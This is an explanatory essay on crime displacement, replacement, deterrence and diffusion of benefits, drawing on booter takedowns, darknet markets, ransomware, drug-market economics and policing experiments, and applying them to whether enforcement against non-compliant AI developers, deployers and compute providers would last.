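# Crime displacement and whether enforcement against non-compliant AI developers, deployers and compute providers would last

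## What displacement is, and which AI enforcement is in question

Crime displacement is the movement of offending to another place, time, target, method or type of offence after enforcement makes the old way harder. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that make a target fail). About half of the sites were back within days, but without most of their visitors. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the worldwide volume of attacks fell and then recovered in about six weeks.

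Twenty-three of the booters did not return, which is a respectable result for one operation. But attacks had resumed by March 2023, so the operation did nothing for the owner of a game server that went down that month. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken the customers, or that users switched to other services and methods of attack. They also argue that shrinking the trade from a mass market to a problem of skilled individuals would be a significant win, even if the attacks never stopped altogether.

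The same uncertainty applies to binding rules for artificial intelligence, under which a regulator might fine a developer, shut it down or cut off its computing power. The regulator could win its case and change very little because others took up the work, or it could win one case and deter a dozen firms it never investigated. Criminologists have separate terms for these outcomes.

### What can follow enforcement

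Suppose thieves steal bicycles outside a railway station, and the station puts up cameras. Displacement occurs if the same thieves respond by changing their crimes instead of stopping. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police forces, distinguishes five forms. The thieves may move to the next station (place), come at night when nobody watches the screens (time), switch to electric scooters (target), wear a railway worker's jacket while they cut the lock (method), or start picking passengers' pockets (offence).

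Guerette calls displacement benign when the new offending does less harm than the old, for example when robbers turn to petty theft or a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one. Displacement is malign when offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

Replacement is different, although some writers list it as a sixth form of displacement. In replacement, the police catch the bicycle thief, and the second-hand dealer who bought from him finds another supplier. *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (National Research Council, 2014) reports that police made 94 drug arrests within three months at one Milwaukee street corner in the mid-1990s, and the market there continued to thrive. Displacement depends on the options open to the offender the police disrupted, so a long prison sentence can end it. Replacement depends on whether customers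 still want the product and how easily a newcomer can start selling it, which no sentence for the first seller changes.

Sometimes the offending stops. Guerette points out that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, and that hotel guests who steal small items will not look for a hotel that leaves its alarm clocks unsecured. A commuter who can no longer speed on the usual road is unlikely to take a longer one just to speed.

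Enforcement can also reduce offending beyond the places or people it targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, the bicycle thieves who hear about the cameras but don't know how far they reach may also avoid the library next door.

Putting these together gives the net effect:

Net effect = offending prevented at the target − offending displaced − offending by replacements + diffusion of benefits

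In Guerette's example, crime falls by 100 offences in the target area and rises by 50 in a comparison area because of displacement, which leaves a net reduction of 50. If thefts at the library had also fallen by 20, the net reduction would be 70. These changes are hard to measure. If offenders move to a jurisdiction that shares no data, or switch to offences that victims seldom report, the displaced crime is left out of the calculation and the operation looks more effective than it was. The calculation also counts all offences equally, so an evaluator who cares about harm has to weight them.

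Enforcement prevents offending by two main routes, which respond differently to displacement and replacement. One is deterrence, where people refrain from an offence because they expect to be punished, as when a driver slows down for a speed camera. The theory goes back to the eighteenth-century writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who held that the effect depends on how severe, certain and swift the punishment is. Certainty of being caught has much stronger evidence behind it than the other two, according to the US National Institute of Justice in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). The National Research Council separates general deterrence, the effect of the threat on everybody, from specific deterrence, the effect of punishment on those who have suffered it.

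Incapacitation works without a threat, since a thief in a cell cannot cut locks at the station. In *Incapacitation*, Bushway puts the best modern estimates at two to five serious crimes prevented per year of prison time. He expects the figure to fall as a country imprisons more people, since the additional prisoners offend less often. Replacement undermines incapacitation most directly, because a new offender takes the place of the one arrested. It undermines deterrence less, because a threat, if credible, also reaches would-be replacements.

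### How four criminal businesses work

A darknet market is an anonymous online marketplace, reached through software such as Tor, that hosts many independent sellers. The operator runs the site but sells no drugs. *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (2025) lists the features that let strangers trade there: vendor ratings, customer feedback and escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the deal is done. Incognito Market, which ran from October 2020 to March 2024, charged sellers an admission fee and 5% of every sale, and kept users' cryptocurrency in an in-house "bank". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* (2026), it had more than 1,800 vendors and 400,000 buyer accounts and sold over $105 million of narcotics. Its owner, Rui-Siang Lin, paid staff out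 of the commission and made more than $6 million. He closed the market himself, stealing at least $1 million of users' deposits and then threatening to publish their histories unless they paid him. Buyers can switch between sellers up to a point, as sellers can between markets. A vendor whose market disappears loses the ratings earned there but still has stock and suppliers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in its account of Europol's 2026 threat assessment that new markets appear as police close others.

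Booters sell to people who could not mount an attack themselves. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes, enough to knock a home connection or an unprotected server offline. Many customers are teenagers who want to win an online game or disrupt a school exam. Most booters earn very little, although a few large ones have made thousands of dollars a month. An operator needs a domain name, hosting, a way to take payment and a source of attack traffic, which smaller booters can buy from larger ones. Operators are easy to replace, and many started as customers, but far fewer suppliers provide the wholesale capacity. When Vu and colleagues logged the automated requests that still arrived at seized sites, ten vendors accounted for 97% of them.

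A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal operator controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The operator rents it to customers, who use it to send spam, flood a target with traffic or install other malicious software. The customers and the people paid to spread the infection change over time, but the infected machines are the main asset and can outlast the business. Vu and colleagues cite Conficker, one of the largest botnets, which defenders neutralised by diverting its traffic to their own servers. Years later, after extensive clean-up efforts, millions of machines were still infected. Capturing a botnet's control servers can therefore stop it from operating while leaving all the computers infected.

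Ransomware groups are the most elaborate of the four. Their software locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many groups also steal data and threaten to publish it. The group supplies the software and the brand, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. LockBit, for example, sold access to its ransomware to affiliates with no connection to one another and supported them in their attacks, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Organised Cybercrime*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how brokers sell access to networks they have already broken into and others launder the proceeds. *Ransomware groups business structure*, a chart by Europol, the EU's police agency, lists recruiters, a legal team and ransom negotiators among the staff, and botnet services among the outside suppliers. Some of the older groups paid salaries,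 with holiday and sick pay.

The affiliates are the replaceable people in ransomware. Computer Weekly reported that their numbers have grown, and that they compete for work and keep a smaller share of each ransom than before. Brands are replaceable too. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, shows Conti and Egregor accounting for fewer British victims as ALPHV, LockBit and Hive accounted for more. eucrim's *IOCTA 2026*, a summary of the Europol assessment, reports more than 120 active brands by 2025 and attributes new ones partly to police disruption and partly to competition among the groups. The two British agencies conclude that going after single strains is "akin to treating the symptoms of an illness", as quoted by The Record. That criticism is fair when an operation only shuts down a brand, but weaker when it removes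 the developers, because affiliates can switch brands much faster than they can write reliable encryption software.

### The AI targets and the acts of enforcement

A rogue AI deployer here means a person or organisation that develops, hosts or offers AI in defiance of binding rules. An AI system that acts against its own operators is a separate problem. Authorities can take four main kinds of enforcement action, though their legal powers vary by jurisdiction.

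A fine takes money but leaves the offender able to offend, so it has to work through deterrence. An order to stop also relies on the recipient's fear of what will follow a refusal. Seizure takes away servers, domain names, accounts or chips. It is the counterpart of a takedown, the police term for seizing or disabling the infrastructure of an illegal service. Cutting off computing power depends on a third party, such as a data centre that ends a contract or a supplier that stops shipping chips. Seizure and cutting off computing power both incapacitate the target without imprisoning anyone. Cutting off supply is most promising where there is a chokepoint, meaning an input that many offenders need and few suppliers provide. How well each measure holds depends a good deal on which of four kinds of target it is aimed at.

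A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, using very large amounts of computing power. It has a known address, named directors, investors and paying customers, and all four acts can reach it. Displacement would mean that the company moved its training to a country without the rule, or continued the forbidden work under another description. Replacement would mean that a rival took up the forbidden work. If customers simply left for a competitor that obeys the rules, that would be neither, because the offence would have ended. A count of cases is a poor measure of the net effect here, because one prohibited training run may matter more than a hundred small services. A shift from a frontier model to a much weaker one would be benign displacement if the harm the rule is meant to prevent grows with capability.

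A small company that sells a service built on existing models is easier to close and easier to reopen. It may consist of a few people, a website and an account with the developer whose model it uses. If a regulator closes a firm that sells cloned voices, its owners can register another company the next month, and people unconnected to them can copy the product. But like a small booter that resells a larger one's capacity, such a firm depends on its supplier. The supplier of the underlying model can cut it off and refuse its successor too.

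Compute providers rent out the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. A provider can break the law itself, for instance by serving a customer it was legally required to refuse. An authority can also enforce the law against developers and deployers through their provider. Displacement takes a different form in each case. A punished provider may keep serving forbidden customers through a reseller or foreign subsidiary, while a developer that loses access may find the same capacity elsewhere. Data centres are large, expensive and difficult to hide, but a customer can switch quickly if another provider has chips to spare.

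The last case is an anonymous operator running an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An authority has nowhere to send a fine or an order. It can seize a domain name or a rented server, but the operator can set up another, much as the booters did in December 2022. If the operator rents computing power, the provider can end the contract once it knows what the customer is doing. If the operator owns the hardware, the authority must first identify the person, and an arrest would still leave the model with everyone else who had downloaded it.

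## What theory predicts about displacement and deterrence

### Why blocked offenders do not always go elsewhere

For much of the twentieth century, most criminologists believed that crime came from the character and upbringing of criminals, so they assumed that locks and cameras could change where it happened but not how much of it there was. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, call this a "dispositional" bias. The assumption was hard to refute because, as the criminologist Ken Pease pointed out in a passage they quote, if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal variation in crime rates.

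By contrast, routine activity theory, which Cohen and Felson published in 1979, implies that removing targets should cut crime without displacing any of it. The theory holds that a crime needs a willing offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone to guard it.

Rational-choice theory falls between the two. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, proposed that each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", meaning the opportunities, costs and benefits attached to it, and that one offence can substitute for another only if these are similar. After Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets, motorcycle thefts fell, presumably because a thief without one stood out, but car and bicycle thefts did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars are harder to steal and that bicycles are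 less useful as transport.

Displacement should usually be partial. A thief who could have stolen bicycles but chose motorcycles presumably preferred motorcycles. If motorcycles are no longer an option, some thieves will choose not to steal at all rather than steal bicycles. Switching also takes effort. The criminologist John Eck described one part of this as "familiarity decay", meaning that offenders are least likely to switch to places, times, targets and methods they do not know.

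Displacement can be large even if the argument holds. If the second choice is almost as good as the first, nearly all offenders will move. A drug vendor who can open the same shop on another darknet market, for example, loses little. Hesseling (1994) likewise concluded in *Displacement* that offenders are most likely to move when the other targets are familiar or resemble the original crime. The argument also assumes that offenders already knew their options. An offender forced to look for an alternative may find a more profitable one, in which case enforcement makes things worse.

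### How the benefits of enforcement spread

Clarke and Weisburd give two explanations for diffusion of benefits. One is that offenders overestimate how far the new risk extends. A bus operator in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three. Vandalism and graffiti fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the children did not know how many others had cameras. Similarly, annoying phone calls fell by about 20% in parts of New Jersey after the introduction of Caller-ID, which displays the caller's number, although only 1–2% of customers had it.

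The other explanation is discouragement, which happens when the reward no longer justifies the effort, even though the risk of arrest is the same. Burglars on one British housing estate had been stealing cash from coin-operated gas and electricity meters. A prevention project removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, but burglars could then no longer count on finding a meter in any given home, and the risk of burglary fell across the estate.

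Clarke and Weisburd were making a case for diffusion, and they gathered these examples from evaluators who had come across it by accident. The examples show that diffusion happens, but not how often. Bluff also wears off, as it did in some drunk-driving crackdowns once drivers learned how small the risk was. People who run illegal services for a living can count the prosecutions, so they are probably harder to bluff than schoolchildren.

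Drug markets fit this optimistic view least well. Clarke and Weisburd cite a review of 18 police crackdowns by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. Ten of the studies measured displacement, and the four that found it all concerned drug markets.

### Why markets replace the sellers they lose

Analyses of replacement usually start with *Risks and Prices*, a 1986 essay by the drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates its argument that enforcement works almost like a tax. If police seize a third of all drugs year after year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume and add the cost to the price. Dealers also charge for the risks they take, as deep-sea divers do. A dealer who would demand $500,000 to serve a prison term and has a 50% chance of serving it needs an extra $250,000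 to stay in business.

Removing sellers raises the price, and the higher price attracts new ones. How many enter depends on the cost of setting up. Suppose 100 established sellers each sell 10 units a week of an illegal product. Each unit costs them $20, including compensation for the risk of prison. At $20 buyers want 1,000 units a week, and they want 20 fewer for every dollar the price rises. Police then arrest 40 sellers. The other 60 can supply only 600 units, so the price rises to $40, and a newcomer could earn $200 a week above costs. If newcomers expect to trade for ten weeks, they will keep arriving until ten weeks of profit only just covers the cost of setting up.

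| Cost of setting up | Price settles at | Arrested sellers replaced | Weekly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $21 | 38 of 40 | 980 |
| $1,000 | $30 | 20 of 40 | 800 |
| $2,000 | $40 | none | 600 |

The same 40 arrests cut sales by 2% or by 40%, depending on the set-up cost. Continued enforcement can have the same effect as a higher set-up cost. If newcomers expect to last only five weeks, they must recover $1,000 from 50 units instead of 100, which requires a price of $40, so none of them enter. A single round of 40 arrests is therefore a much weaker policy than enforcement that makes every newcomer expect to last only a short time.

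Two features of the example matter for other markets. Buyers who are reluctant to give up the product push the price higher. In the $1,000 case, they buy less but their weekly spending rises from $20,000 to $24,000. The example also assumes that the surviving sellers cannot expand. A street dealer may be near his limit, but a website can often take on many more customers at little cost, so the surviving sites may take over the trade before any newcomer arrives.

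American drug enforcement fits the theory poorly. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, was only a quarter as high. They still hold that the theory works on average in the long run. Their possible explanations for the mismatch include less violence between dealers, slow reactions to changes in risk, and released prisoners who return to dealing because few employers will hire them. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, concluded that prohibition raises prices far above those of a legal market, but that there is little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. This evidence suggests that a basic level of enforcement has a large effect and that adding to it in an established market has a much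 smaller one.

New markets may be easier to suppress than established ones. When there are few dealers, buyers struggle to find them and each dealer attracts more police attention. If the market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk to each dealer halves. In most of the models that Caulkins and Reuter review, a market that reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size will keep growing on its own. The evidence is thin, because markets that never grew leave little data. Drugs such as PCP and mescaline may have stayed rare because of policing or because fewer people liked them. Still, this is a reason to act against an illegal service before it has many users.

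Enforcement can also raise the cost of something sellers need, and its effect then depends on how sellers pass that cost down the chain. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and sells for $500,000 on the street. If interdiction raises the border price to $75,000 and each trader passes on only the extra dollars, the street price rises by about 5%. If each trader instead adds a fixed percentage, it rises by 50%. Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s followed the percentage pattern, but prices were falling at every level of the trade, perhaps for a common reason rather than because traders passed on lower costs. When an input already makes up a large part of the final cost, as computing power does for the biggest AI models, raising its price noticeably raises the final price under either assumption.

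### When a threat is enough

The standard condition for deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this means that the threat deters when

p × f > g

where p is the probability of punishment, f is its cost to the offender in money, and g is what the offence would bring in beyond the best alternative. If an offence is worth $10,000 and the chance of punishment is 5%, the punishment has to cost more than $200,000. At a 50% chance, anything above $20,000 will do.

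In theory, then, a government could halve the number of detectives, double the penalties and deter just as much crime. Becker saw the appeal, since detection is expensive and fines cost society almost nothing. But he also noted that judges widely believed the probability of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment. If they are right, his model implies that offenders prefer risk. A simpler explanation is that offenders are impatient, so a sentence that may come years from now deters them little, however long it is. Penalties also have a practical limit, since nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own.

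Becker's condition also accounts for displacement, because the best alternative to a crime may be another crime. Suppose a fraudster makes $10,000 from email scams and faces an expected punishment of $4,000, which leaves $6,000. Phone scams would leave him $4,500 after expected punishment, and a legal job would pay $3,000. If police raise the expected punishment for email scams to $6,000, he switches to phone scams. To get him into the legal job, they must bring the returns on both kinds of scam below $3,000. A good illegal substitute therefore makes it easier to deter a particular offence but harder to reduce crime overall.

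A safe jurisdiction limits the punishment a government can effectively threaten. If a fraudster can move for $5,000 to a country that will not prosecute him, he will leave rather than face an expected punishment above $5,000 at home. Beyond that point, heavier penalties make offenders leave instead of comply. A government can raise the limit by making the move more expensive, for example by barring those who leave from selling to customers at home.

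### Measuring how much moved

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a way to compare the offending that moved with the offending that stopped. They called it the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ):

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of offences in the target area, B the number in its surroundings, and C the number in a control area that the operation should not affect. 0 marks the period before the operation, and 1 marks the period during or after it. Dividing by C adjusts for changes across the whole region, such as a cold winter that reduces theft.

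Suppose offences in the target area fall from 100 to 60 and those in the surroundings rise from 100 to 110, while the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.010, and the denominator is 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040. The quotient is −0.25, which means the 10 extra offences in the surroundings offset a quarter of the 40 prevented in the target area, leaving a net reduction of 30.

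A quotient above 0 points to diffusion of benefits. If offences in the surroundings had fallen to 90, the quotient would be 0.25 and the net gain would be 50 fewer offences. A quotient above 1 means that offending fell by more in the surroundings than in the target area. At −1, displacement cancels the gain in the target area, and below −1 it exceeds that gain. If offences in the surroundings had risen to 150, the quotient would be −1.25 and there would be 10 more offences than before. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, by Ratcliffe and Breen, reproduces a table from Bowers and Johnson that describes a programme with a quotient below −1 as "worse than doing nothing".

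These readings hold only if offending fell in the target area, a condition Bowers and Johnson insist on. If the target had risen to 120 and the surroundings to 110, the quotient would be 0.5, which looks like diffusion although crime rose in both places. The quotient is also a proportion, so −0.25 could describe 10 offences or 10,000. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C* therefore lists a separate measure, the total net effect, for the overall result.

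Chance is a more serious problem. In *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, Wheeler (2018) explains that nobody can put a confidence interval around the quotient, and offers a statistic built from differences instead of ratios. In the worked example, if offences occur independently and at random, the net gain of 30 has a 95% interval from roughly −8 to 68, before allowing for chance in the control area. The operation may therefore have achieved nothing, although the quotient of −0.25 looks precise.

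The result also depends on which surrounding area the evaluator chooses. Ratcliffe and Breen warn against a uniform ring around the target, because it may include streets across a river, busy road or gang boundary that offenders would not cross. A website has no neighbouring streets, so an evaluator must decide which other services its users might choose. Because the quotient counts offences, not offenders, it cannot distinguish displacement from replacement.

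### Conditions that favour displacement and replacement

Five conditions follow from these theories, and an investigator can check each of them before an operation.

- Re-entry is cheap. The test is how long a closed seller or a newcomer needs to earn back the cost of starting, including the time it takes to win customers' trust.
- Demand persists. If customers search for another supplier or pay more after a closure, replacements have a reason to come. If they bought mainly because it was easy, many will stop.
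- Skills and tools are portable. When Canadian banks relaxed their rules on cashing cheques in the late 1970s, the people behind the resulting wave of cheque fraud were mostly professionals already committing credit-card fraud. An operation that leaves offenders with their software, contacts and expertise leaves them able to do the same.
- A safe jurisdiction is within reach. The offender must be able to work from it and still serve the same customers, so the cost of moving and the reach of the law at home both count.
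- There are many substitutes. What matters is how many other offences, targets or suppliers offer a similar reward for similar effort and risk, and whether the operation covers them too.

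## Controlled experiments on policing and punishment

Theory predicts that displacement is usually partial, but not how large it is. Controlled experiments are the most reliable way to measure it. Researchers compare places or people under extra enforcement with similar ones under the usual regime, preferably assigned at random. Most of these experiments tested police patrols, and a few tested threats and punishments on probationers and computer intruders.

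### An experiment built to find displacement

A few corners, bars and apartment blocks can account for half of a city's offences. Hot spots policing concentrates officers on these places instead of spreading patrols evenly. In a Police Executive Research Forum survey of 176 American departments, nearly nine in ten used the tactic against violent crime. The usual objection is that offenders will just move somewhere nearby.

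Early trials looked for displacement only as an afterthought. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) reported an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was designed to measure it. The researchers chose one area with heavy drug dealing and violence and another with heavy street prostitution. They drew two rings around each area, one of adjacent blocks and one slightly further out, and neither ring received extra policing. To give displacement a good chance of appearing, they rejected sites enclosed by a physical boundary and sites whose surroundings already had so much crime that displaced offences would not have shown up. They also preferred crimes committed for money, because those offenders would feel the most pressure to carry on.

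*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes intense enforcement. In the drug area, nine narcotics officers replaced the usual two, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. In the prostitution area, two officers worked full-time, undercover policewomen ran seven operations against clients, and the city fenced off a patch of woodland. Officers who made an arrest in the rings had to justify it. Twelve trained observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each, in nine waves before, during and after the operation, and counted what they saw on the street.

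Prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70% in the first month, from about three observed events per visit to one. Drug activity fell by 55%. Neither moved into the rings. After adjustment for citywide trends, prostitution in that first month was 63% lower in the inner ring and 55% lower in the outer one. Drug activity also fell in both rings, by between 33% and 80% depending on the period, but it had been so rare there that the declines were not statistically significant.

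The team also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested in the two areas. Only three prostitutes and six people from the drug area said they had moved their business. Most lived nearby, knew the streets and had regular customers. Dealers also feared the people who controlled other corners, and one said that working on someone else's turf was "how people get themselves killed."

The evidence in the team's final report to the US Justice Department, *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2004), is more mixed. It records more discarded condoms, needles and broken glass in the outer ring of the prostitution area midway through the operation. An ethnographer who worked there found more cases of movement than the interviews had, including some beyond both rings. The report describes this movement as sporadic and small. Changes of method were more common,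 and some would have looked like a fall in crime to an observer on the street. Some prostitutes began to arrange meetings with clients in advance, which kept them off the street, and one man in the drug area stayed out of sight on Mondays and Thursdays, when the narcotics squad came.

The design's second weakness is that the researchers found no suitable comparison areas in Jersey City, so they could only adjust their figures for citywide trends in calls to the police. The experiment is therefore good evidence that street offenders resist moving a block or two, but weaker evidence on how much total offending fell.

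### What the reviews found

Larger claims rest on reviews that pool many evaluations. The most important, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, containing 78 tests. Crime fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests.

They expressed the results as standardised effect sizes, where 0 means no difference from the comparison places and about 0.2 counts as small. The average was 0.132, which is roughly what their conversion formula gives for a fall from 100 offences to 79 at the treated places with no change elsewhere. The effect was 0.109 in randomised trials and 0.171 in the weaker designs. It was largest for drug offences, at 0.244, and smallest for violent crime, at 0.102. Programmes that tried to change the place, for example by dealing with a derelict building, had a larger effect (0.164)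 than extra policing alone (0.108).

Forty tests also reported an effect size for the surrounding streets. The average was 0.086 in favour of diffusion of benefits. Twenty-nine tests pointed towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement, but only one of the 11 displacement results was statistically significant. It came from a trial of foot patrols in 60 violent crime hot spots in Philadelphia. Even there, the patrols prevented 53 violent crimes after displaced crimes were subtracted, according to *A location discrete choice model of crime*.

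Three other reviews covered different kinds of operation. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) included crackdowns and problem-solving as well as patrols. Cody Telep and colleagues (2014) looked at areas larger than hot spots. *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) reviewed programmes in which officers stop and question pedestrians.

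| Review | Studies found | Crime in the target area | Crime nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braga and colleagues | 65 | Small fall (0.132) | Small fall (0.086) |
| Bowers and colleagues | 44, of which 16 pooled | Significant fall | No significant change, leaning towards a fall |
| Telep and colleagues | 43, of which 20 pooled | Significant fall | No significant change |
| Petersen and colleagues | 40, including studies of health and attitudes | 13% fall | 7% fall |

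The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same evaluations appear in more than one of them. The exact effect sizes also deserve little weight, though the direction is much more certain. Braga (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, argues that the standardised measure is not comparable across studies of places, since one study may count crime on a street block and another in a whole neighbourhood. In the 2019 review, the average effect was also larger in journal articles (0.200) than in theses, reports and working papers (0.060). Braga had run three hot spots evaluations himself, and according to the review, he might be uncomfortable contradicting them. Still, a statistical correction for missing studies only reduced the average from 0.132 to 0.103.

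Nearby crime fell partly because of the uncertainty that Clarke and Weisburd described, since offenders in Jersey City did not know where the operation stopped or how long it would last. Incapacitation also contributed. Some of the people whom police took off the target streets had probably been offending in the next street as well, so their absence reduced crime in both. A nearby fall caused by incapacitation would last only until those offenders came back or others replaced them.

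The figures for drug offences fit poorly with Sherman's older review, in which all four cases of displacement involved drug markets. Dealers' fear of selling in other dealers' territory may explain why street markets rarely moved one block, but it does not rule out a longer move or a switch to selling by phone.

### The objection that researchers looked too close and too briefly

Most of these studies could detect displacement only to neighbouring streets, so an offender who began committing crimes across town instead would have counted as a success. Some displacement is also too scattered to stand out from the normal variation in crime rates, as Pease warned, and even a larger study might miss it.

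Evaluators have also looked mostly for displacement to other places. In a 2009 review of 102 evaluations of preventive measures such as locks and cameras, Guerette and Bowers found that only 5% of the tests for displacement looked for a shift to another time. Of those tests, 36% detected one, compared with 23% of the tests for a move to another place. Researchers probably tested for a shift in time mainly where they already suspected one, so 36% is not an estimate for crime in general. But it suggests that displacement to other places, though the most studied form, is not the most common.

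The effects of enforcement can also change over time. In Kansas City, foot patrols significantly reduced violent crime over the first 30 days but not over the whole study. Displacement can take time to appear. When one scheme put gates across the alleys behind houses, burglars later began to enter through the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

The most serious challenge comes from Bogotá. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) point out in *Place-based interventions at scale* that the median hot spots study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to detect a small increase in crime spread over many neighbouring streets. In 2016 they worked with the city on a trial of 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. The city chose at random which would get more police, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or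 neither. Patrol time on the 756 segments assigned more police rose from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. The police reallocated time within each patrol area rather than adding officers. The researchers tracked crime on 77,848 other segments within 250 metres of those in the trial.

On the treated streets, the two programmes together prevented an estimated 100 reported crimes, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across the city, reported crime rose by about 800, or 2%. That is roughly one extra offence for every hundred nearby street segments, too small an increase for an ordinary study to detect. The 90% confidence interval for the citywide change also includes zero, so the trial does not establish that the programmes increased crime, but it does make a large benefit very unlikely. The journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues,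 2021), rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

Within this total, property crime rose by an estimated 990 offences while violent crime fell by 177, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who finds police on one street still wants money and tries another, whereas someone who does not start a fight one night may have no reason to start it the next. They cite similar findings that drunk drivers in India took other routes to avoid checkpoints and that Mexican drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased.

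Braga and colleagues, working from an earlier version of the Bogotá paper, raise two objections. Many of the experimental streets were next to one another, so patrols on one street could have affected crime on the streets it was compared with, and the categories of violent and property crime overlapped. The first objection has some merit, though the Bogotá researchers tried to address it by comparing treated streets with streets further away. They also surveyed about 24,000 residents to check that changes in reporting had not distorted the police figures.

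The American and Bogotá trials conflict less than their conclusions suggest. American trials typically added patrols to a few dozen places and found modest local reductions in crime. The Bogotá trial added them to hundreds of places and found that small increases in crime over a wide area could cancel the local reductions. It is better evidence about the net effect on a city, though the American trials are better evidence about the effect on neighboring areas. The Bogotá result should carry more weight for offenders who work for money and have many similar targets.

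### Certainty, severity and visible risk

Patrols work mainly by making offenders think that police will catch them. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making long prison sentences longer deters enough crime to justify the cost. The evidence for certainty concerns the chance of getting caught, and there is much less evidence about what happens afterwards, such as the chance of conviction or prison.

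Several patrol trials fit this conclusion. In Peterborough, England, unarmed community support officers visited hot spots for 15 minutes, three times a shift. Crime fell by 39% relative to comparison places, although penalties had not changed, and nearby streets also benefited. In Philadelphia, uniformed patrols in areas that software had identified as risky cut property crime by 31%, while officers in unmarked cars made no significant difference. Unmarked cars raise the actual risk of arrest, perhaps by more than marked ones, but they give thieves no reason to stop if the thieves don't notice them.

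Information can deter crime without any patrols. Blattman and colleagues describe another randomised trial in Bogotá, by Nussio and Norza Cespedes, that publicised the number of arrests at particular locations. Reports of planned crimes fell at those locations, and reports of crimes of passion did not. This is almost the opposite of the patrol trial's result, but the two are compatible because planned crime is the easiest to deter from a particular place and also the most likely to move elsewhere.

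A crackdown may also deter crime in a neighbourhood while making some of the people police stop there more likely to offend. Petersen and colleagues found that pedestrians whom police had stopped later reported more offending, worse health and more hostile attitudes to the police than others did. Many of the studies they reviewed could not establish whether the stops came before these outcomes, and police may stop people who already offend more. Only one of the crime studies was a randomised trial.

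### Warnings to named people, and swift punishment

Focused deterrence directs the threat of punishment at particular people instead of places. The best-known example is Operation Ceasefire in Boston in the 1990s. Police, prosecutors and community workers identified the gangs behind most of the city's youth killings and called members to meetings. They warned that if anyone in a gang shot somebody, the authorities would pursue the whole gang for every offence they could prove, down to unpaid fines and probation violations. They also offered help with jobs and treatment. When a gang ignored the warning, the authorities acted quickly and told the other gangs what had happened.

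The approach raises the certainty of punishment without hiring many more police, because carrying out a threat against a few dozen known people takes few resources. Because the warning names a person, it also still applies when that person moves to another street or takes up another kind of crime.

Braga, Weisburd and Turchan pooled 24 evaluations of such programmes in 2018 and found an average effect of 0.383, nearly three times the figure for hot spots. The effect was strongest for programmes aimed at gangs and groups and weaker for those aimed at street drug markets. None of the 24 evaluations was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. Cities also tend to launch these programmes when violence is unusually high, so it might have fallen anyway. The programmes probably do reduce crime, but by less than the pooled average.

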